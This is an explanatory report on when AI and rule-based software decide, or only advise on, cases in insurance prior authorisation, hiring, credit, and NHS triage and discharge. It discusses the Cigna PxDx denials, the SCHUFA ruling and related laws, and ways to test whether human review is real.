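# AI as decision-maker in patient triage, insurance, tax, licensing and hiring

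## What separates an AI that decides from one that advises

Staff at hospitals, insurers, tax offices, licensing authorities and employers have long decided people's cases, using computers to store and sort the files. Some organisations now let an artificial intelligence (AI) system decide some of the cases. Outsiders find it hard to tell how many, because the same software can advise in one office and decide in another.

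Some treatments need prior authorisation, which is an insurer's approval before the treatment starts. Suppose a doctor prescribes a diabetes drug that needs it, and the clinic sends the insurer the diagnosis, the treatment history and some blood results. At one insurer, an AI system condenses the file to a page and marks the passages relevant to the coverage rules. A nurse reads the page, opens the lab report because a date looks odd, and approves the drug. At another insurer, the AI system finds that the same file meets the rules and sends the approval to the pharmacy without anyone at the insurer opening the file. The patient gets the drug either way and would probably notice only a difference in speed.

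The nurse worked with *decision support*, meaning output that a person weighs before making the decision. The other insurer made an *automated decision*: an outcome that takes effect on a person's case without anyone having judged that case. The last few words carry the weight. Somebody wrote the coverage rules, and a manager may read the weekly totals, but none of these people judged this patient's request. (Statutes draw the line in their own ways.)

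The definition does not require AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers systems that follow predefined rules as well as those that learn from data. *Automating prior authorization without AI* (Myshko, 2026) describes a rule-based programme, run by the US health-data company Surescripts, that approves some requests without anyone opening the file. When a doctor signs a prescription, the software pulls data from the patient's electronic record and compares them with the coverage criteria. If they match, the request is approved, which took 18 seconds in the 2025 pilot. About 34% of requests are approved this way. The software marks the rest as lacking evidence and, instead of refusing them, passes them to whatever process the clinic used before.

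That comes close to *approve-only automation*, a design in which the AI may grant requests by itself but must send every possible refusal to a person. US state laws push insurers in the same direction. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*, nearly all of them let AI flag, recommend and pre-screen requests but leave denials to a clinician.

### From recommending to deciding alone

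Plenty of arrangements lie between the careful nurse and the unopened file. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, found 17 distinct roles for language models in 113 papers on decision-making. Five forms are enough for most handovers:

- The AI recommends. It proposes "approve", and a person accepts or changes the proposal.
- The AI filters, so that some cases never reach the person at all.
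- The AI ranks. Every case stays on the list, but the person starts at the top and may not get to the bottom.
- The AI decides unless stopped. The outcome goes out at five o'clock unless a reviewer pulls the file.
- The AI decides alone.

Recommending is often the safest of these, but its weakness is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Organisations usually watch for this through the *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that a human reviewer changes. A low rate can mean either that reviewers agree with a good system or that they have stopped reading its outputs.

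Filtering and ranking are harder to classify as deciding or advising. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assessed a recruitment tool before a municipality built it into its hiring. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. In the lightest of three possible set-ups, it collects applications and drops anyone who lacks a mandatory requirement, and recruiters assess everybody else as before. In the middle version, its ranking replaces the separate scores that the recruiter and the hiring manager used to give. They still meet to choose, but they no longer arrive with their own assessments. In the fullest version, there is no meeting. Candidates above a cut-off go on to a personality test and an interview, and the rest are rejected.

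A hiring manager makes the final choice in all three set-ups, so the municipality could truthfully tell the public that a person decides who gets the job. However, the tool makes an automated decision to reject candidates below the cut-off. Even the lightest version does this on a smaller scale when it drops someone over a missing requirement. The same process can therefore support a person's decision about some candidates while automatically refusing others. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the general point, in a discussion of research teams, that an actor that controls which alternatives others see can shape a decision without having any right to approve it.

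An AI whose decisions take effect unless a reviewer stops them also produces both human and automated decisions. A person has judged the case if a reviewer opens the file and lets the outcome stand, but not if the deadline passes with the file unopened. Unless the organisation logs which happened, it cannot say how many automated decisions it makes.

### Who issues the decision and who answers for it

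*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) distinguishes two things people often confuse: authority, meaning who issues a decision, and accountability, meaning who must justify it, explain it or bear its consequences. The nurse in the example has both. When software approves or refuses alone, it has the authority, but whichever employee answers the phone is still accountable.

The researchers interviewed 16 US workers who use such systems. Doctors made the final decision and were accountable for it. Bank staff had to pass on the decisions of automated underwriting, software that approves or refuses loans. One banker said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could not tell them why. The shift was subtler in management. A recruiting director could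 reject the system's recommendation, but anyone who did so had to explain their choice to the team, so colleagues usually accepted it.

Lee and colleagues call the bankers' position an accountability-authority asymmetry. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common it is, and each role in the study came from a single sector, so some of the difference may be due to banking or medicine rather than the AI's place in the process. The mechanism is still plausible. The EDPS uses a harsher term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame much as the front of a car takes the impact. Software cannot be held accountable, so accountability always falls on people, and an organisation can choose whether it falls on people who could have changed the outcome.

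### How a file becomes an outcome

Three kinds of system do this work. *Fixed rules* are written conditions, such as that the diagnosis is type 2 diabetes, the patient has already tried an older drug, and the blood value exceeds a stated limit. If every condition holds, the software approves. The same file always gets the same answer, and staff can point to the condition that failed. Rules do badly with circumstances that their writer did not foresee and facts that nobody entered in the record. Surescripts deliberately chose rules over AI. Its chief medical information officer told Myshko that the company did not want a human review process, which AI still needs because it "is not perfect yet".

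*Statistical scores* come from a model that has learned from past cases which features went with which outcomes. For a new request, it estimates the probability that the request meets the criteria, say 0.93. Someone has to choose a threshold before that score can lead to a decision. With a threshold of 0.90 the request is approved, and with a threshold of 0.95 it goes to the nurse. Raising the threshold lets fewer bad requests through but leaves more good ones waiting. An organisation can also set two thresholds, approving requests above the upper one, refusing those below the lower one and sending the rest to staff.

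All this works best if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 93 in 100 of the requests it scores at 0.93 should qualify. But even a calibrated model may have learned to predict what the insurer used to decide instead of what the policy covers. *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026), which summarises a study by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, raises the concern that algorithms trained on insurers' past decisions will lock in the flaws of those decisions.

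*Language models*, the technology behind chatbots, take in free text such as a doctor's letter and produce text in return, which makes them useful for files that fixed rules can't handle. To get an outcome from one, an organisation has to make it choose from a short list ("meets the criteria", "does not", "unclear") or give a score, and then attach a consequence to each answer. The instructions set part of the threshold, for example by telling the model how readily to answer "unclear". If the model states how confident it is, that figure may not match how often it is right. Chappidi and colleagues gave language models different roles on the same clinical cases and found that the choice of role could change the output and the decision.

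Real tools mix the three. The municipality's recruitment tool scores simple questions by rule and free-text answers with language models, then combines the weighted scores into a ranking. Human evaluators score a minority of candidates instead. Brännström and colleagues point out that the list the recruiter receives doesn't show which candidates those were.

### Wrongful refusals, wrongful grants and the base rate

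A system that sorts cases into yes and no can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful refusal* denies something to a person who was entitled to it or qualified for it, and a *wrongful grant* gives something to a person who was not. The number of each depends on the quality of the system and on the *base rate*, which is the share of all cases that have the feature the system is meant to detect.

Insurance has an unusually high approval rate. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to US public insurance for older people, approved more than 93% of prior authorisation requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. Suppose 930 of 1,000 requests really qualify, and an AI system correctly judges 90% of those that qualify and 90% of those that do not.

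| | AI approves | AI refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request qualifies | 837 | 93 (wrongful refusals) | 930 |
| Request does not qualify | 7 (wrongful grants) | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 844 | 156 | 1,000 |

The AI is wrong about one in ten requests, both among the 930 that qualify and among the 70 that do not. It therefore refuses 93 requests that qualify and 63 that do not, so about 60% of its 156 refusals are wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of its approvals. If only half of the requests qualified, the same system would be wrong in 10% of its refusals. Overall accuracy hides these differences. Approving every request would be 93% accurate, compared with 90% for the AI, but would let through all 70 requests that do not qualify.

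The figures are illustrative, and the 93% is the share of requests insurers approved, which may differ from the share patients were entitled to. Some evidence suggests that patients were entitled to more. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives an *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, of 67% for Medicare Advantage denials. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most, so the 67% is not a reliable estimate for all denials. An organisation can produce a table for its own caseload by *shadow running*, which means letting the AI decide real cases in parallel, without effect, and comparing the results with careful human judgements.

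The same two errors look different from field to field:

- In patient triage and discharge, staff decide how urgently someone needs care, where to send them and when they can safely leave; rating a patient as less urgent than they are is *under-triage*, and the reverse is *over-triage*.
- Insurers decide whether to authorise a treatment in advance and whether to pay a claim afterwards.
- Tax authorities decide how much a person owes, and can wrongly disallow a relief or wrongly accept one.
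- Licensing and permit offices decide who may drive, build or trade, and a wrongful grant there can injure people who never applied for anything.
- Employers decide which applicants to interview and hire, and they rarely find out about a wrongful refusal, because they never see the rejected person work.

### Why organisations hand decisions over, and how far they have gone

Organisations give mostly practical reasons for letting AI decide. In insurance, the main one is to shorten queues. Insurance Business' *Health insurers reduce prior authorization by 6.5 million* reports a target of processing about 80% of electronic requests in real time by 2027. A person probably could not read most of those files at that speed. Prior authorisation is also expensive, and Stanford Health Policy notes that automatic approval of clear cases could free scarce reviewers for difficult ones. For staff management,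 the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) lists greater consistency and objectivity, along with efficiency, among the potential gains from software that takes over managers' tasks.

These are reasons to expect a benefit, but there is less evidence of one. Surescripts reports that doctors abandoned 4% of requests after automation, down from 22%, though that is a vendor's figure for a system without AI. Mello and her colleagues found no public data showing whether insurers' AI makes outcomes better or worse.

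Most workplace surveys still find people in charge. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) concludes that most algorithmic management tools, meaning software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work, assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions. Estimates of how many workers these tools affect depend heavily on the question asked. One 2024 survey of EU workers put the share at 42.3%, while a survey of firms from the same year found that only 14.5% used them. In the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, respondents said that the tools improve their decisions but that accountability for those decisions is unclear.

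The best recent evidence for the United States is Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a probability survey of 1,106 employed adults from July 2026. In it, 20% of respondents said that AI now handles at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. AI usually does only part of a task. Even in software design, where AI does the most, only 10% of the workers who do that task have AI carry out most or all of it.

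Executives describe more advanced use. Nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, play some role in decisions at their organisations, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). The software company SAS commissioned that survey, and "some role" covers everything from summarising a file to closing it. The consultancy Deloitte found that 60% of executives regularly use AI, by their own description, to support their decisions. By contrast, O'Bannon (2026), in *Workplace Trust in AI*, reports that 97% of US workers turn to human judgement before AI. That figure comes from a company that sells an AI résumé builder, and it measures whom workers trust, not who settles a customer's case.

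People who have the final say over an AI's output may seldom change it much. Workers told Epoch AI that they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. Some of those outputs must have been good enough to need little editing, but we can't tell from the survey which ones were good and which ones nobody checked.

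## How to tell who actually makes the decision

An organisation can learn far more about who checks the AI's outputs in its own workflow than any survey could show, because it has the logs and can watch people work. The workflow owner's assurance that a human is in charge doesn't help much, since it usually means that someone's name is on the letter, and people can sign decisions they haven't assessed.

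Five questions get most of the way to an answer:

1. What happens to the case if the person does nothing?
2. How long do they have for each case, and what can they see in that time?
3. How often do they override the AI, and in which direction?
4. What does disagreeing cost them?
5. Which cases does the AI remove before anyone looks?

These questions work best on one outcome at a time, since a person may judge every refusal in a process where software handles the approvals. A reviewer can trace a few dozen recent cases with that outcome from the decision letter back to the original file, and put the questions to both the person who clicks the button and their manager.

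### Reading the answers

If the system's outcome takes effect even when the reviewer does nothing, every case that nobody opened was an automated decision. If the case waits, someone at least has to act, but a pre-ticked box or a button that accepts the whole queue still favours the system's outcome. Waiting can also amount to a refusal that nobody made, because a patient whose request sits in a queue doesn't get the treatment.

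The average time per case is the reviewers' total hours divided by the number of cases. Two nurses who each have six hours a day for reviews and receive 720 cases a day between them have one minute per case, which is enough to check a lab value but not to read a thirty-page file. Averages can mislead, because a good reviewer may pass obvious cases in seconds and spend ten minutes on a hard one. It therefore matters how the reviewer knows which cases are obvious, because if the AI marks them, it may be deciding them too.

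The information on the reviewer's screen also matters. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary and recommendation can check that the recommendation follows from the summary, but cannot tell if the summary left out a failed treatment.

An easy way to measure how much effort it takes to overrule the AI is to time a reviewer reversing a case. If accepting takes one click and reversing takes a form, a written reason and a supervisor's approval, busy reviewers will accept. Disagreeing can also have social consequences, as it did in the recruiting team that Lee and colleagues heard about. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) suggests that people may follow a computer's advice because it seems rational or infallible, or because they want to minimise their own responsibility. The second motive makes sense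 for an individual reviewer, who can blame the AI for a mistake made by following it but not for one made by overriding it.

The final check is to compare the number of cases that came in with the number that a person opened. Managers often don't notice the difference because their dashboards count only the cases that reached a reviewer.

Some answers matter more than others. If an outcome takes effect by default or no person sees the case, careful review elsewhere in the process makes no difference to that case. The reviewer's time and information limit how much judgment was possible, while overrides and the consequences of disagreeing give some evidence of how much took place. A reviewer with ten minutes, the full file and the freedom to disagree may still not pay attention, so the procedure is better at detecting automated decisions than at confirming that a person made the decision.

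### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The override rate doesn't show how many of the AI's errors reviewers miss. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 refusals in each of two offices, and reviewers in each office reverse 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. In the first office, the AI got 20 cases wrong, and the reviewers read every file and caught all 20. In the second, the AI got 200 wrong, but the reviewers read only one file in ten, chosen at random. They caught all 20 errors in those files, and the office sent out the other 180 wrongful refusals.

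If reviewers never reverse a correct output, the override rate is

$$\text{override rate} = e \times r \times s$$

where $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $r$ is the share of files that reviewers read, and $s$ is the share of errors they spot in the files they read. One number can't pin down three unknowns. The logs give a rough value for $r$. To estimate $e$, someone has to judge a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing what the AI recommended.

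An organisation needs to measure how often reviewers reverse the AI's recommended approvals separately from how often they reverse its recommended refusals, because a combined rate can hide a difference between the two. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals, and reviewers reverse 100 of the approvals and none of the refusals. The overall reversal rate is 5%, which looks like active supervision, but it didn't help anyone who was refused. The AI may recommend refusal only in clear cases, or reviewers may get into trouble for approving cases.

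### A ranked list read to page one

A recruiter receives 400 applications that an AI has ranked, 25 to a page, and picks six people to interview from the first page. The recruiter made the decisions about those 25 applicants and may have judged them with great care. Rejecting 19 of them could be counted as a 76% override rate. But the AI decided the outcome for the other 375 applicants, who will be rejected when the vacancy closes without anyone having judged their applications.

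The recruiter could have clicked through to page two, but being able to look at a case is different from judging it. Even without any AI, a recruiter who reads applications in order of arrival and stops after 25 leaves 375 people unjudged, and they have a grievance too. But a ranking, unlike arrival order, is an assessment of the applicants, and a flaw in it can push the same kind of applicant down every list.

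### A credit score that the bank nearly always follows

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), is better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely a consumer is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

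According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". For the five questions, this shows only that the override rate is low. The score makes the decision if a low one is enough to close the application. But if bank staff open each file, have information besides the score and reach the same answer, then they are making the decisions and the score is simply a good one.

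This example is hard because someone would have to go to the bank to find out. The bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score, and SCHUFA doesn't handle the application. Anyone who applies the questions only inside their own organisation will miss a decision that a supplier has already made.

### Denials signed in bulk

In March 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna. After a patient has had a test or treatment, software checks whether the diagnosis on the bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, called medical directors, who signs the denial.

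Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files. "We literally click and submit," one told the reporters, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 70 doctors working full time for two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

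On paper, PxDx automates only approvals. It passes the first question, because no denial goes out without a doctor's click, and the fifth, because every denial reaches a doctor. It does badly on how much time the doctor has and what the doctor can see. Disagreeing could also count against a doctor. ProPublica reported that each medical director received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who stopped to open files would have fallen behind. No override rate is public. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said its output was "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

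Muney also said Cigna wanted PxDx because sending a claim past a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests than to review them. PxDx made it cheap to deny those claims. Before adding one nerve test to the list, Cigna estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials.

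Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed Cigna's denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled in his favor. One case can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrongful, and Cigna probably couldn't have known either, because so few were appealed.

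Cigna rejects this account. Cigna (2023) called PxDx a simple process that speeds up payment to doctors, and in a longer reply Cigna gave these facts:

- It applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so nobody goes without care.
- It pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically.
- Medical directors review the mismatches, and a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.
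- It matches codes and involves no algorithm or AI.

Cigna's lawyers said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, that the doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

Some of this is persuasive. If a test is only worth paying for with certain diagnoses, a claim may need no more judgement than comparing two codes. But then the rule determines the outcome and the doctor only signs it. If the claim needs a doctor's judgement, 1.2 seconds is too short to exercise it. The point about AI doesn't affect who decides, and the 94% refers to the approvals, which nobody has complained about.

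In July 2023, patients sued Cigna over its use of an algorithm called PxDx. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, which Cigna read as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this reading conflicts with the plan's plain language. He also found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. He dismissed several of the legal claims and let others proceed, and found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had an insurance claim go through PxDx. A judge has to take plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so he did not rule on whether they were accurate.

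No court has yet done so. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed on 24 August, lists two remaining plaintiffs. They would ask the judge on 29 October 2026 to let them represent a wider class of patients, and replies would run into 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Where the law draws the line

Some legal tests depend on whether a person was really involved, and others on how much the software's output influenced the result. An organisation can pass one kind and fail the other.

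Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the first test is human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU treats this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

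The word "solely" seems to exempt anyone who adds a human at the end. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court closed much of that gap by holding that the score itself is a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise OQ couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't have one to give.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling relies on a factual finding that low scores almost always led to refusals. The court didn't say how often would be enough. Under the ruling, close agreement with a score counts against a lender, even though it doesn't show who judged the case. That is defensible, because an applicant can more easily prove that a score influenced decisions than that staff weren't paying attention. The same reasoning probably covers page two of the recruiter's list and denials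 signed in bulk, though the judges ruled only on credit scores. An insurer in the EU would face a further obstacle, since Article 22 allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

In February 2025 the same court decided case C-203/22, about an Austrian customer who couldn't get a cheap mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. After this ruling, a company would find it hard to give a customer the answer SCHUFA gave OQ. In November 2025 the European Commission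 proposed loosening Article 22, partly by clarifying that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Parliament and the member states must agree before this becomes law.

The UK has moved further from the EU's prohibition. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose automated-decision rules took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the result. A click every 1.2 seconds would almost certainly not count as meaningful involvement. The bank's case is less certain than under the SCHUFA ruling, because it would depend on what the loan officer did.

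California's privacy regulator has written the most practical test of whether a person is involved in a decision. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making on matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions overlap heavily with the second and fourth questions. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that banks and health insurers hold, so the rules matter most for employers.

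Colorado's 2024 AI act uses influence as its test. It covers AI output that helps to make an important decision and could alter it, which would include the ranked list and the credit score even if a diligent person reviews them at the end. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026 and have continued to debate its contents, so anyone operating there should check which version applies.

The EU AI Act also covers systems that only advise. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates creditworthiness as high-risk, with few exceptions, even if a person signs off on the decision. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand the output, resist automation bias and override it. These duties are now due to apply from December 2027. They probably wouldn't apply to PxDx, because the act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, so Cigna's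 point about AI would matter here.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a narrower concern, which is whether clinical software is a medical device that it must regulate. Decision support escapes only if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information about a patient or about medicine in general.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
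- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA excluded software for time-critical decisions, partly because a clinician in a hurry can't do that review. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, so developers should use the newer version. Software that sends a patient home without a clinician fails the third condition. The FDA's test doesn't cover any of the three examples, since even PxDx is used only to settle who pays after treatment. The fourth condition is still a good standard for any review screen.

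| Test | Applicants below page one | Score the bank nearly always follows | Denials signed in bulk, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions | Automated | Depends on what bank staff do | Automated |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably automated | Automated, and the scoring agency makes the decision | Probably automated |
| UK 2025 act | Probably automated | Depends on what bank staff do | Almost certainly automated |
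| California privacy rules | Probably covered | Data largely exempt | Data largely exempt |
| Colorado 2024 act | Probably covered | Probably covered | Doubtful, if the software only matches codes |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Probably outside |
| FDA test | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

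## Patient triage and discharge

Errors in triage and discharge can stay hidden for a long time because the patients who needed more care have gone home.

Suppose a woman with asthma has been wheezing since last night and contacts her general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who handles most first requests for care in Britain. Her request goes through four steps:

1. She describes her symptoms, and someone asks follow-up questions, such as how often she has used her inhaler.
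2. Someone rates how urgent the problem is, from "emergency" down to "look after it at home".
3. Someone picks a destination, which could be the hospital's accident and emergency department (A&E), a GP, a pharmacist or her own sofa.
4. Someone finds a time, say 11:40 this morning.

Mistakes carry forward. If nobody asks about the inhaler, an excellent doctor may still under-triage her.

Software already does the first step of triage alone in some places. England's National Health Service (NHS) has piloted an AI triage tool in the NHS App, which patients use to reach its services. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the tool asks patients questions, adapts its follow-ups, requests photos and writes a summary for a clinician.

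In general practice, staff mostly still confirm how urgent a request is and where the patient should go. About 1,000 English practices, roughly a fifth, use PATCHS, an online request system whose AI warns patients and staff of possible emergencies. According to its entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, the AI is meant to help people make triage decisions, "not to replace human judgment". University of Oxford researchers who are evaluating such tools write that final decisions remain subject to human review, and they treat fully automated triage as an ambition.

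Automation has gone further in deciding when patients are seen. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* describes Smart Triage, a Rapid Health product that more than a million patients can now use to book GP appointments. A tool has to decide how urgent a request is before it can offer a slot, so a practice that lets bookings go through before anyone reads the request is also automating the decision about urgency.

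Two hospital sites have let software discharge patients whom no clinician had assessed. General chatbots take anyone who asks through the first three steps with no clinician involved.

### England's plan for the NHS App

On 3 July 2026 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, announced a national rollout of the triage tool. According to its announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool chooses whether to direct patients to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care. More than 200,000 patients should have it within 12 months, starting in London, and all users of the app by April 2028. Patients can still phone their practice.

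The tool's authority is less clear than the dates. According to NHS England, the tool "either directs them [patients] to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. Sending a patient to a pharmacy when nobody has read the request is an automated decision, while informing a clinician is decision support. HTN reports that in the pilot a clinician reviews each case before the patient hears back, and Ragu Rajan, a senior partner at the pilot practice, says that the AI "doesn't replace clinical judgment". Both accounts could be accurate if the national version will drop this review for some destinations. Review matters most for pharmacy and self-care, since an under-triaged patient would end up there.

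The pilot took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. People debating the pilot have cited evidence on phone queues and on how well an AI's ratings match those of GPs.

The evidence on ratings is a preprint, posted before peer review. It is probably *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, although the abstract doesn't name the practice. The researchers compared urgency ratings from a product called Visiba Triage with those of GPs, on an eight-level scale, for 649 patients who asked for same-day appointments between January and June 2024. The ratings agreed for 83.7% of patients and differed for about 106.

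Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. The researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two raters assigned ratings at random, each in their usual proportions. With $p_o = 0.837$ and the reported $\kappa = 0.69$, $p_e$ is about 0.47, assuming the ordinary, unweighted kappa. The tool's agreement is good, but less impressive than 83.7% suggests, because random ratings would have matched for nearly half the patients and the tool achieved about 69% of the possible improvement over that.

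When the tool and the GP disagreed, the tool more often gave the more urgent rating. GPs reclassified none of the tool's non-urgent patients as emergencies. This is the most reassuring result in the preprint, but 649 patients is a small sample for detecting a rare error. If the tool missed an emergency in one request out of 300, a sample of that size would still show no misses about one time in nine. Among 200,000 patients making one request each, the same rate would mean more than 650 missed emergencies. The GPs' ratings may also have been wrong, because nobody followed the patients to see who turned out to be seriously ill. Patients aged 60 and over were markedly less satisfied than younger ones.

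### The 29% fall in phone queues

NHS England's headline result was that the pilot cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. Trust the Evidence, a newsletter that scrutinises medical claims, looked for the source of this figure. Its article *The Miracle Statistic Revisited* (2026) reports that the preprint on the Sussex pilot contains no analysis of phone queues or call volumes, and that the practice's website had no evaluation either.

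After several weeks, NHS England told a journalist at the *Sunday Express* that the figure came from an internal evaluation. Staff had compared monthly averages from the practice's phone system before AI triage (December 2024 to April 2025) and after it (December 2025 to April 2026). Trust the Evidence then asked whether the evaluators had fixed their method in advance, got no reply, and complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation. In a later post, Trust the Evidence (2026) reports that the regulator upheld the complaint, and that on 30 August it formally requested the evaluation, the monthly figures and the definition of "queuing". In a 2025 letter about other NHS App figures, the regulator had already said that when government uses data in public, everyone should have access to the data, its source and its limitations.

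Comparing the same months in two years keeps winter illness from distorting the result. But data from one practice, with no comparison practice, can't show what caused the fall. A new receptionist, more appointments or a different phone menu might have done it. *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, notes that NHS England has also left out how many patients used the tool, how much demand moved from the phone to the app, and what happened to the practice's total workload.

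The shift in demand could account for the whole result. If 1,000 people a week used to phone, 290 of them now use the app, and the easier route attracts another 200 who wouldn't have phoned, then phone contacts fall by 29% while total requests rise by 20%. Patients who dislike the 8am queue would still be better off, but the practice would have more work. Even if the 29% figure is sound, it doesn't measure under-triage, because a tool that wrongly sent people to the pharmacy would also shorten the queue.

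RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes an independent evaluation with Oxford that may provide better evidence. It starts from the premise that little is known about what works, for whom and in what setting. NHS England committed to a national date before the evaluation was finished.

### Discharging patients from skin-cancer clinics

At a dermatology congress in Vienna, researchers led by Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London reported the clearest case of AI deciding alone in medicine (HealthDay, 2026). The patients were on urgent pathways for suspected skin cancer at two hospital sites, and the software was a class III medical device, the highest-risk category.

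The software first checked that each image was dermoscopic (a magnified picture of the skin) and of good enough quality. It then classified the lesion, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses. If it classified the lesion as benign, the patient was discharged without a clinician's review. High-risk cases went to a teledermatologist, a specialist who assesses patients from pictures.

In all, 8,391 patients went through this pathway, and 86% consented to autonomous decisions. The main results were:

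| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software classified the case as suitable for discharge | 37% | 32% |
| Software actually discharged the patient, after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Teledermatologist discharged a further | 24% | 25% |

The software and the specialists together discharged about half of all patients, and the software made half or slightly more of those discharges. The software discharged roughly 2,100 to 2,600 people, depending on how many patients each site had.

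Routine follow-up fell to 12%, compared with 27% under standard teledermatology. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy (tissue removed for testing), compared with 43% in face-to-face care. The researchers estimate that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time, or about 20 minutes a patient, and raised capacity by 62%.

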